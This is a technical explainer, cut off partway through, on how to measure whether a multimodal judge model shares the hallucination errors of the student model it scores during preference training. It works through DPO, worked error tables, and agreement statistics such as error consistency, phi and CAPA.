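# Measuring error correlation between a multimodal judge and the model it supervises

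## What does it mean for a judge to share the student's errors?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers usually build one from two parts trained beforehand. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of numerical vectors, and a language model produces the answer from those vectors and the question. Much of the literature calls this a vision-language model.

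These models hallucinate, which here means that their answers contain statements the image contradicts or does not support. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), the traffic light in the picture is red and the model answers "green". *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) sorts such errors by how much of the picture they concern. In an object-level error, the model gets the kind, number or position of objects wrong, such as calling apples peaches. In an attribute-level error, it gets the object right but its color, shape or posture wrong. Scene-level errors concern the image as a whole.

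One common remedy is preference training, which makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers than rejected ones. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026), for example, applies it to object hallucination. Checking many thousands of answers against their images takes people a great deal of time, so developers often use another multimodal model, the judge, to decide which answers to prefer. The model being trained is the student. The judge's verdict is its decision to accept or reject an answer, or to prefer one of two answers.

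The judge hallucinates too. It can still catch most of the student's mistakes if it hallucinates on different images, but if it makes the same mistakes on the same images, it approves them.

### The training loop

*LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) describes one version of the loop. The student generates several answers to one question about one image, using random sampling so that the answers differ. The judge then scores every pair of answers in both orders, because the order can sway its verdict, so five answers require twenty comparisons. Adding up the scores gives each answer a total, and the answers with the highest and lowest totals become the preferred and rejected answers in a preference pair. The student trains on many such pairs and then generates new answers, and the loop repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

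In one example from that judge's own training data, the image contains a small train. One answer says the train has six cars, the other says it has four red cars, and the second is preferred because four is the right number. A judge that miscounted the cars as six would have preferred the first. Both answers also describe the train as traveling, and choosing between them can't correct this shared error. A separate assessment of the four-car answer notes that the train is stationary but still gives the answer 85 points out of 100.

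*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the large model Qwen3-VL-235B to label each answer as grounded in the image, partially grounded or not grounded. These labels count as +2.0, +0.5 and −2.0 in the student's reward. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an open model to check the separate claims in each answer, and in one of its set-ups the student is its own judge.

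Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method that many of these loops use to learn from preference pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimizes, for each pair, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the question with its image, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. The student assigns an answer probability π, and a frozen copy of the student from before training assigns it probability π_ref. The parameter β > 0 controls how close training keeps the student to that copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside σ, called the margin, grows when training raises the odds of the preferred answer against the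 rejected one, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

The image's true content enters the formula only through the choice of y_w, which the judge makes. When the judge prefers the wrong answer, the update that should suppress a hallucination makes it more likely and makes the right answer less likely. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) traces this to DPO's assumption that every preference is reliable. DPO's weighting of the pairs does not correct the problem. At the first step the student and its frozen copy are identical, so every margin is zero and right and wrong pairs carry equal weight. Later, the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived gives a pair more weight when the student's own ordering contradicts the label. A reversed pair therefore gets the most weight when the student has already moved toward the right answer.

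The harm from a wrong verdict depends on whether it recurs. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) derived the margin that minimizes the expected DPO loss for a pair of answers. If the labels favor one answer with probability q, the best margin for that answer is log(q/(1−q)). If the judge prefers the right answer in 85 out of 100 verdicts on some kind of question, the best margin is log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, which is smaller than a more reliable judge would produce but still favors the right answer. If the judge prefers the right answer in only 40 out of 100, the best margin is about −0.41, and the student learns to favor the wrong answer. The derivation is idealized because it lets the student fit each pair separately, but it explains why errors of the same frequency can have opposite effects.

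This is the difference between random and systematic error. A systematic error depends on features of the input or the answer, so it recurs whenever those features do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) draws the same distinction for human raters: neural networks often tolerate much random label noise, but standard training does not remove the one-directional error that systematic noise adds.

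### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose a student answers 1,000 yes/no questions about images and gets 200 wrong. Judges A and B answer the same questions and each get 150 wrong, so both are 85% accurate. Each judge accepts the student's answer if it matches the judge's own answer and rejects it otherwise. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when the judge and student both get a question wrong, the judge accepts the student's error.

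Judge A is wrong on 30 of the student's 200 errors:

| | Judge A right | Judge A wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student right | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Student wrong | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Judge B is wrong on 120 of them:

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Student right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Student wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

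The two judges have the same accuracy because accuracy depends only on the bottom rows, which are identical, but the rows above them differ. Error-conditional agreement is the share of the student's wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. It is 30 of 200, or 15%, for judge A and 120 of 200, or 60%, for judge B. The false rejection rate is the share of the student's right answers that the judge rejects. It is 120 of 800, or 15%, for A and 30 of 800, or 3.75%, for B.

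Judge A fails at the same rate whether the student is right or wrong, so its errors are independent of the student's. At these accuracies, chance alone would produce 30 joint errors, but judge B and the student have four times as many. Statistics such as kappa and phi express this excess as a single number.

The practical difference is easiest to see if the developer keeps only the accepted answers as training examples. Judge A accepts 710 answers, of which 30 (4.2%) are wrong. Judge B accepts 890, of which 120 (13.5%) are wrong. B seldom rejects a right answer, which is a real advantage. Each judge makes 150 errors, so the one that wrongly accepts more answers must wrongly reject fewer. B also agrees with the student more often, so on a casual look it might seem the better judge.

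A student that copied its judge's answers completely would end with 150 errors under either judge, because the two judges are equally accurate. Judge A would correct 170 of the old errors and introduce 120 new ones, while judge B would correct 80 and introduce 30. But the outcomes differ once some of the judges' mistakes are random. Suppose A's mistakes are random, with a 15% chance on each verdict. The best DPO margin then favors the right answer on every question, and the student can become more accurate than its judge. Suppose B's verdicts are also partly random, but with a 60% chance of a mistake on each question that the student gets wrong. The margin on those questions then favors the wrong answer, and collecting more verdicts from B only confirms that preference. Low overlap still doesn't guarantee good training, because if A's mistakes were systematic instead, its 120 false rejections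 could become lasting new errors.

The example assumes that the judge's verdict follows from its own answer to the question, but real verdicts do not always do so. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) separates misjudgments in which the judge misperceives the image from those in which it answers a direct question about the image correctly but still fails to mark down the false description. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, slightly more than half of the misjudgments were of the second kind. Error-conditional agreement counts both kinds because it measures only what the judge accepts.

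### Why two models fail on the same images

A shared vision encoder is the most obvious cause. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for clearly different images that CLIP, an encoder many open multimodal models used at the time, maps to nearly the same vectors. Two models built on CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to do badly on the same kinds of visual detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. If student and judge both receive vectors that fail to separate a dog facing left from a dog facing right, neither has much information for telling them apart. But the encoder is only part of the problem. Veikherman and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect whether a model's internal vectors contained the evidence for the right color, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Most of these failures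 arose after encoding, so giving the judge a different encoder may not prevent it from repeating them.

The student and judge may also be built on the same language model or on related ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, agree more often when both are wrong. A vision model from the Llama family and a related language-only model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. That comparison measures inherited language behavior, not visual error, but a judge relies on the same language component when it assesses an answer.

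Models that share no components could still make correlated errors if their training data overlaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists shared training data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as plausible reasons. The study used only text and did not isolate any of these causes, so shared training data is a credible but unproven explanation for correlated visual errors.

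A judge and student can also share errors when both guess from language habits instead of the image. *ReactBench* (2026) attributes hallucination partly to objects that often occur together in training data and to language models whose expectations override weaker visual evidence. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar subjects, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models to count. The models gave the familiar, now incorrect, answer in 75.70% of cases. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 16 newer models with 554 pairs of original and altered images. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the originals to 49.5% on the altered images, where people scored 97.5%, and 77% of the models' errors were the usual count. Such errors are especially awkward for a judge. Random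 miscounts would scatter over several numbers, but two models that both fall back on habit give the same number, so the student's wrong answer appears to confirm the judge's.

Choosing a judge from another developer probably reduces the overlap in errors without eliminating it. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each image that the question concerned and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The questions on which the blur made little difference partly overlapped across six models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 over all pairs of models, 0.51 within a model family and 0.37 across families. But a model can be insensitive to the image and still guess correctly, and on one of the benchmarks the insensitive answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The correlations therefore show that different models are insensitive to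 the image on similar questions, which is likely to lead to shared errors, but they don't measure how often those errors occur.

### Measuring the overlap and predicting its effect

To find out whether a particular judge shares its student's errors, one can fill in a table like those above using the student's answers, the judge's verdicts and a trustworthy record of which answers are right. The record is the hardest of these to obtain, since another model's labels may contain the same mistakes.

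The table doesn't show whether the overlap forecasts the result of training, because the student changes as it trains. Suppose training under judge B removes half of the 80 errors that B rejects and changes nothing else. B then accepts 120 of the student's 160 remaining errors, so error-conditional agreement has risen from 60% to 75% without any change in the judge. If training removed all 80, B would accept every remaining error, and the hallucination rate would stop falling, reaching a plateau at 12% of the answers. The same arithmetic gives a plateau of 3% for judge A. Real training also makes some right answers wrong and carries corrections over from one image to another, so a plateau may come earlier or later than such a table implies. Testing the forecast requires training students under judges with different overlap and having people check the answers as training proceeds.

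## Which statistics capture shared errors?

The tables for judges A and B show how often the student and each judge fail together. Several statistics reduce the four counts in such a table to one number, which makes it easier to compare many judges or stages of training. These statistics differ mainly in what counts as agreement and how much of it is attributed to chance.

### Raw agreement and error consistency

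Raw agreement is the share of questions on which the student and the judge are both right or both wrong. It is (680 + 30)/1,000, or 0.71, for judge A and (770 + 120)/1,000, or 0.89, for judge B. Two accurate models agree on most questions however their errors are related. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gives the example of two independent models that are each right 95% of the time and agree on 90.5% of items. Judge A's 0.71 also looks like substantial agreement, although its errors are unrelated to the student's.

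Error consistency subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to test whether image classifiers and people fail on the same pictures. Let p be the student's accuracy and q the judge's. If their errors were independent, both would be right on a share pq of the questions and both wrong on a share (1−p)(1−q). The expected agreement is therefore

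$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

and error consistency is the excess of the observed agreement over this value, divided by the distance from it to complete agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With p = 0.80 and q = 0.85, the expected agreement is 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71. Judge A's error consistency is therefore 0, and judge B's is 0.18/0.29, or about 0.62. A negative value would mean the errors coincide less often than expected by chance. Error consistency uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between human raters, but applies it to whether each answer is correct instead of to the answers themselves.

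*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives error consistency a more concrete interpretation, in which one model copies whether the other is right or wrong on some share of the questions and succeeds or fails independently on the rest. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, the share also depends on which model copies. By the paper's formula, judge B would have to copy the student on 56% of the questions to produce its table, whereas the student would have to copy judge B on 71%.

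Unequal accuracies also lower the maximum possible error consistency. Judge B makes only 150 errors and the student makes 200, so the two can agree on at most 950 questions, which gives a maximum of 0.83. For a judge with 97% accuracy the maximum is 0.22, even if the student also gets all 30 of the judge's errors wrong. Klein and colleagues prove that error consistency is 0 whenever exactly one of the two models is perfect. Because the maximum changes with the student's accuracy during training, error consistency may fall from one month to the next even though the judge still accepts the same proportion of the student's errors.

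Error consistency provides information that accuracy does not. Athreya and Malladi asked 45 vision models to recognize objects from black silhouettes and compared their errors with those of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of these matched the error consistency between people. In 37% of the possible pairs of models, the more accurate model made less humanlike errors.

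### Error consistency as a covariance

The same authors show that error consistency is a rescaled covariance. Write s = 1 when the student answers an item correctly and s = 0 when it does not, and define j in the same way for the judge. The expression sj + (1−s)(1−j) equals 1 when both are right or both are wrong, and 0 otherwise. Multiplied out, it is 1 − s − j + 2sj. Averaging this over all items gives the observed agreement, and multiplying out the formula for expected agreement gives a nearly identical expression:

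$$c_{\text{obs}} = 1 - p - q + 2\,\overline{sj}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = 1 - p - q + 2pq$$

The bar marks an average, so the first expression contains the share of items on which both models are right. Subtracting leaves twice the difference between that share and pq, which is the covariance of s and j:

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s,j)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Judge B and the student are both right on 77% of the questions, so the covariance is 0.77 − 0.68 = 0.09, and 2 × 0.09/0.29 is again 0.62. Two judges with the same accuracy can have such different values because the accuracies determine p and q but not the covariance.

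The phi coefficient divides the same covariance by the standard deviations of s and j:

$$\varphi = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,j)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

This is the Pearson correlation computed on ones and zeros. It is 0 for judge A and 0.09/0.143, or about 0.63, for judge B.

Researchers disagree about whether to use error consistency, a form of kappa, or phi, the Pearson correlation for binary variables. Geirhos and colleagues left out the Pearson correlation because they considered it unsuitable for measuring agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, objects that kappa mixes the dependence between errors with how common the errors are. The choice hardly matters for judge B, as the algebra shows. The denominator of error consistency, 1 − c_exp, equals p(1−q) + q(1−p). Halving the numerator and denominator gives error consistency the same numerator as phi, and makes its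 denominator the arithmetic mean of those two terms. Phi's denominator is their geometric mean, which is never larger. Phi is therefore always at least as far from zero as error consistency. The two are equal when the models are equally accurate, and they differ more as the accuracies diverge. For the judge with 97% accuracy whose errors all fall on the student's errors, error consistency is 0.22 and phi is 0.35.

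Phi has a practical advantage for developers who combine the verdicts of several judges. If k judges have an average phi of φ̄ between their errors, the Kish formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges they are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average phi of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The formula for this estimate requires a Pearson correlation, so you can't simply substitute error consistency for phi.

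### When there is more than one wrong answer

Two models that both get a yes/no question wrong have given the same answer, but when there are more options, their wrong answers may differ. Suppose a traffic light is red, the student answers "green" and the judge's own answer is "yellow". Error consistency counts this as agreement because both are wrong, even though the judge would reject the student's answer.

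The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of items that both models get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. Suppose the 1,000 questions had four options each, judge B still shared 120 of the student's 200 errors, and it accepted an answer exactly when it matched its own. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 90 of the shared errors, the rate would be 75%, and judge B would accept 90 of the student's 200 errors, for an error-conditional agreement of 45%. If they matched on only 40, the rate would be 33% and error-conditional agreement would be 20%. Error consistency would be 0.62 in both cases. Under this acceptance rule, error-conditional agreement is the share of the student's errors on which the judge is also wrong, multiplied by the same-wrong-answer rate.

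Whether a match rate of, say, 50% is high depends on how often the models would match by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses random choice among the wrong options as its baseline, which gives a rate of one-third on a benchmark with four options per question and 0.127 on another, where most questions have ten.

However, models favor some wrong options over others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 and its smaller version four-option science questions, with the right answers spread evenly over the letters. Both chose D only about 15% of the time, and the bias persisted when the options were shuffled. Two models that both avoid D will match on more than a third of their shared errors for that reason alone. Similarly, if two models each answer "four" on 60% of the visual counting questions they miss, they will match on at least 36% of their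 shared errors, even if nothing connects their answers on particular images.

Ding's remedy is a label-permutation null, a simulated baseline that preserves how often each model gives each wrong answer. It takes the questions that both models got wrong and shuffles each model's answers among them. The match rate over many shuffles shows how often the models would agree because of their answer habits alone. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed the same 15 of 46 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them, or 67%, against 31% under the null. With Claude Opus 4.7 the match was 6 of 12, against 27%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Ding calls the comparison exploratory. Some questions may also have a wrong answer key, and two models that both answer such a question correctly would appear to share an error.

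A developer assessing a judge should also keep the raw rate, because it determines how many wrong answers get through. The permutation test removes matches that come from a shared habit, which helps to find out whether the models confuse the same particular images. But a judge that shares the student's habit of defaulting to "four" still approves the student's wrong fours.

### CAPA

Chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) accounts for both whether the models fail on the same items and whether they give the same wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) derives it from error consistency by redefining observed and expected agreement.

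The observed agreement uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. If model 1 and model 2 drew their answers at random from these probabilities, both would draw option o with probability p₁(o)p₂(o). Summing over the options O(x) of an item x gives the chance that the two answers match, and averaging over all N items gives

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

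For the expected agreement, let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the right option. Now imagine two independent models that assign these same probabilities to the right option on every item and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. They agree on the right option with probability p̄₁p̄₂. They are both wrong with probability (1−p̄₁)(1−p̄₂), and on an item with n options they then match in one case out of n−1. Hence

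$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

where |O(x)| is the number of options. The normalization is the same as before:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}} - c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}$$

A single question about the traffic light is enough to show the calculation. The light is red, and the models assign these probabilities:

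| | Red (right) | Green | Yellow | Off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Judge C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Judge D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

For judge C the observed agreement is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. For judge D it is 0.06 + 0.07 + 0.06 = 0.19. The expected agreement depends on the averages p̄₁ and p̄₂, which on a real benchmark would come from all the items. If this item were the whole benchmark, the expected agreement would be 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7/3, or about 0.25, for either judge. CAPA would then be about 0.32 for judge C and −0.08 for judge D. The judges are equally likely to be right, but only judge C puts most of its probability on the student's wrong answer.

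CAPA can be computed without output probabilities by assigning probability 1 to the answer a model gives and 0 to the others. The observed agreement is then the share of identical answers, and p̄ is the model's accuracy. In the four-option version of judge B's table, with 90 matching wrong answers, the observed agreement is 0.77 + 0.09 = 0.86 and the expected agreement is 0.68 + 0.03/3 = 0.69, so CAPA is 0.55. With 40 matching wrong answers, CAPA falls to 0.39. If every question has only two options, n−1 is 1 and all shared errors match. The observed and expected agreement then equal those in error consistency, so CAPA is also 0.62.

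Using the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers can change the result a great deal. Goel and colleagues give an example with two yes/no items on which both models prefer the first option each time and are right once. Error consistency is 1, but CAPA is only 0.21 because one model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 while the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Which figure is more useful depends on how the judge produces its verdicts. On these items, a judge that samples its verdicts will sometimes contradict the student, while a judge that always gives its most likely answer will not, however narrow the margin. For the second kind of judge, replacing the probabilities with ones and zeros describes the training signal better.

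CAPA's weakest assumption is that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues adopt it because the letters of a multiple-choice question have no fixed meaning, so there are no stable wrong-answer frequencies to estimate. But Ding's results on option D show that letters can still matter, and in visual questions wrong answers such as "four" or "green" do have a fixed meaning. When the answers are fixed classes, Goel and colleagues suggest estimating how often each model gives each wrong class and using those frequencies instead.

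### Hard items make independent models fail together

All these statistics can be positive for two models that have no weakness in common. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 yes/no questions are easy, and the student and the judge both get all of them right. On the 500 hard questions, the student is right 60% of the time and the judge 70%, independently. Their overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but they share 500 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 60 errors, twice the 30 expected from their overall accuracies. Error consistency and phi are both about 0.21.

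The usual control is to compare items of similar difficulty. If judge B answered these questions, all of its errors and the student's would fall among the hard ones, where chance would produce 60 joint errors. Judge B shares 120 errors with the student, so difficulty explains 30 of the 90 excess joint errors and leaves 60 unexplained.

Kohli applied this idea to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label served as the right answer. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by the entropy of its human labels, which is higher when the labels are spread more evenly, and used it to divide the items into three strata of about equal size. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors separately within each stratum, which preserved the model's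 error rate in that stratum but changed which items it got wrong. Over 10,000 shuffles, the average phi was 0.060, compared with 0.391 in the real data, and no shuffle came near the real value.

Items within each of the three strata still differ in difficulty, so 0.060 probably understates what difficulty contributes. Kohli tested this with a related measure, the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would reach by majority vote. Difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap with three strata and 13.5% with ten. Even with ten strata, at least 66% of the gap remained unexplained on every dataset. The majority label may also be debatable where people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers.

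Human disagreement may also be a poor guide to what models find hard, especially in images. Stratifying by human labels would put CounterCount's altered pictures among the easy items, because people seldom miscounted them, and the models' joint failures on them would then be measured as dependence.

One can estimate difficulty from the models' own results instead, but this has a trap. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the probability that model m answers item i correctly as

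$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_m + d_i)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier items, a measures how well the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The excess correlation is what remains after fitting θ, d and a. In two large sets of multiple-choice results, from 72 and 451 language models, letting d vary across items greatly reduced the excess correlation that earlier methods had found. For some pairs, the excess became slightly negative.

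This does not establish that the models fail independently. When Jo and colleagues fitted the same equation to OpenAI's models alone, the excess correlation among them almost vanished, and it returned as models from other developers were added. This happened because a blind spot shared by every model in the pool is indistinguishable from a hard item. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty and ability can account for any pattern of joint errors. The result of a difficulty control therefore depends on who or what defines difficulty, and a student and judge built on the same encoder are especially poorly suited to define it.

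Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, avoided that problem by measuring difficulty with a separate group of models. They adjusted the error correlations among six leading commercial judges for how hard a set of smaller open models found each item. The average correlation went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one preference benchmark and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The result on the first benchmark doesn't rule out difficulty as a cause, because the two groups' errors were almost unrelated there, with a correlation of 0.07. The commercial judges evidently struggled with different items than the open models did, so the adjustment was unlikely to remove much of the correlation. For a visual judge, image properties such as the size and number of objects would be a useful additional measure of difficulty, since they do not depend on any model's answers.

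The adjusted figure helps in choosing a remedy. If joint errors persist among items of equal difficulty, a judge with different training may catch them, but if difficulty explains them all, another judge of the same ability would probably let as many through. The immediate harm still depends on the unadjusted figure. In the example with 60 joint errors, the judge accepts 30% of the student's mistakes, even though the two fail independently on the hard questions.

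### Splitting free-form answers into claims

A student's paragraph describing an image is seldom entirely right or entirely wrong. To apply these measures, one can split the paragraph into separate claims, as RLAIF-V does, and have a person check each claim against the image.

The answer "A red train with six cars is traveling past a station" contains at least five claims: there is a train, it is red, it has six cars, it is moving, and there is a station. A person marks each claim as right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge is right when it accepts a right claim or rejects a wrong one. Counting the four combinations over many answers gives a table like judge A's, and the formulas for error consistency and phi apply unchanged.

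The same-wrong-answer rate and CAPA also require the judge's own answer, which a rejection does not reveal. One can turn the claim into a question, such as "How many cars does the train have?", and compare the judge's answer with the student's. Someone must then decide whether "sofa" and "couch" count as the same answer. For answers without fixed options, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA that compares the answers directly and sets the expected agreement to pq, which assumes that independent models almost never give the same wrong answer. This assumption is reasonable for long answers but not for colors or small numbers, where wrong answers often match by chance and would be counted as shared errors. Jo and colleagues consider the right baseline for free-form text an open problem.

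Splitting can distort the measurement in several ways:

- One mistake can produce many wrong claims. If the student invents a dog and describes it as brown, asleep and wearing a collar, a judge that believes in the dog may accept four wrong claims. If it rejects the student's only other error, error-conditional agreement is 80% by claims but 50% by mistakes.
- Obvious claims such as "there is a train" raise both accuracies and widen the range of difficulty, which inflates the correlation in the way described above.
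- A split can destroy the error. "The boy on the left is holding a ball" becomes "there is a boy on the left" and "a boy is holding a ball". Both are true if it is the boy on the right who has the ball.
- The splitting is usually the work of another language model, which may drop a claim or reword it into a correct one.
- A judge may catch a false claim on its own but overlook it in a fluent paragraph. If the judge compares whole answers during training, its verdicts on single claims can make it look better than it is.

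Counting each underlying mistake once solves the problem of the invented dog, and keeping the full sentence next to each claim preserves the information about who holds the ball. The last problem can't be fixed this way, so the judge has to assess answers in the same form in the test as in training.

### Choosing a statistic

For yes/no questions, the example gives these values:

| What one wants to know | Statistic | Judge A | Judge B |
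|---|---|---:|---:|
| How many of the student's errors does the judge accept? | Error-conditional agreement | 15% | 60% |
| How many right answers does it reject? | False rejection rate | 15% | 3.75% |
| How often are both right or both wrong? | Raw agreement | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Do errors coincide more often than the accuracies imply? | Error consistency | 0 | 0.62 |
| How much independent evidence would several judges add? | Phi | 0 | 0.63 |
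| When both are wrong, do they give the same answer? | Same-wrong-answer rate | 100% | 100% |
| Do their answers match more than chance, wrong ones included? | CAPA | 0 | 0.62 |

An average over all questions can hide shared errors that are concentrated in one category. For example, a judge's errors may be independent of the student's on most questions but coincide on nearly all questions about counting. Separate tables for objects, attributes and counts would reveal this. Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem with multiple judges. When errors cluster in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

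Error consistency, phi and CAPA also have a limitation that more data cannot remove. They are symmetric, so their values stay the same when the student and the judge exchange roles, even though the exchange changes the training signal. Suppose that on 1,000 items a student with 80% accuracy makes 200 errors and a judge with 97% accuracy makes 30, all on items the student also gets wrong. The judge rejects 170 of the student's errors and none of its right answers. If the 97% model is the student instead, the judge accepts all 30 of the student's errors and rejects 170 of its right answers. In both cases error consistency is 0.22, phi is 0.35 and raw agreement is 0.83.

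The direction reappears when one writes the two acceptance rates in terms of the covariance. For yes/no questions,

$$\text{error-conditional agreement} = (1-q) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,j)}{1-p}$$

$$\text{false rejection rate} = (1-q) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,j)}{p}$$

The covariance is 0.024 whichever model is the student. Dividing it by the student's error rate gives the increase in the judge's error rate on the student's mistakes. When the student's error rate is 20% and the judge's is 3%, the increase is 12 percentage points, to 15%. When the rates are swapped, the increase is 80 points, to 100%, so the judge misses every one of the student's mistakes. The same covariance therefore becomes more harmful as successful training makes the student's errors rarer.

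## Do the judge's own answers show which errors it will accept?

Error consistency, phi and CAPA measure overlap from the judge's and student's answers to the same benchmark questions, scored against an answer key, so they require no verdicts. To compare ten judges with five students on 1,000 questions, a developer needs 15,000 answers, whereas collecting verdicts would require the students' 5,000 answers and 50,000 judgments. When a student changes during training, the developer can reuse the judge's old answers but would need new verdicts on the student's new answers.

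The shortcut assumes that a judge accepts an answer exactly when it matches the judge's own, as in the examples so far, but real judges can depart from this rule. An answer error is a wrong answer the judge gives when it answers the question itself. A verdict error is accepting a wrong answer from the student or rejecting a right one. Training uses only the verdicts, so answer errors matter only if they lead to verdict errors.

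### Four outcomes for a wrong answer

Suppose a traffic light is red and the student answers "green". There are four possible outcomes:

| | Judge rejects "green" | Judge accepts "green" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer is right | The judge catches the error | The judge can answer the question but approves the error anyway |
| Judge's own answer is wrong | The judge may believe the light is yellow | The judge probably believes the light is green too |

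The bottom left cell doesn't harm training. The judge rejects "green" for a bad reason, but the student still gets the right signal about that answer.

In the four-option version of the earlier example, judge B was wrong on 120 of the student's 200 errors and gave the same wrong answer on 90. Comparing answers therefore predicts that it accepts 90 errors, for an error-conditional agreement of 45%. Suppose its verdicts turn out like this:

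| Judge B's own answer | Student's errors | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| Wrong, same as the student's | 90 | 84 | 6 |
| Wrong, different from the student's | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The true error-conditional agreement is 60%. The comparison of answers missed 36 acceptances and wrongly predicted six. In general, if w is the share of the student's errors on which the judge's own answer is also wrong, then

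$$\text{error-conditional agreement} = w\,a_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{right}}$$

where a_wrong and a_right are the judge's acceptance rates when its own answer is wrong and right. For judge B this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. Comparing answers measures w, uses the same-wrong-answer rate as an estimate of a_wrong, and assumes that a_right is zero. If that last assumption fails, even a judge that never shares an answer error with the student will accept some of its mistakes.

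The assumptions are most plausible for short answers with fixed options. Longer answers contain claims that the question did not test. A judge that correctly counts four cars on a train may still accept a false statement that the train is moving. In a preference pair, if the judge would have answered "six" and the candidates are "four" and "five", its own answer does not determine which one it will prefer.

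### Evidence for a link

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MMErroR*, tested whether multimodal models could diagnose faulty reasoning about images. They had GPT-5 write a chain of reasoning with exactly one error for each question, and experts checked the results. In about 32% of the 1,997 chains they kept, the error is a misreading of the image. In the others, it is a misuse of outside knowledge, a misunderstanding of the question, or a mistake in logic or arithmetic. The models were told that each chain contained an error and had to choose its type from these four.

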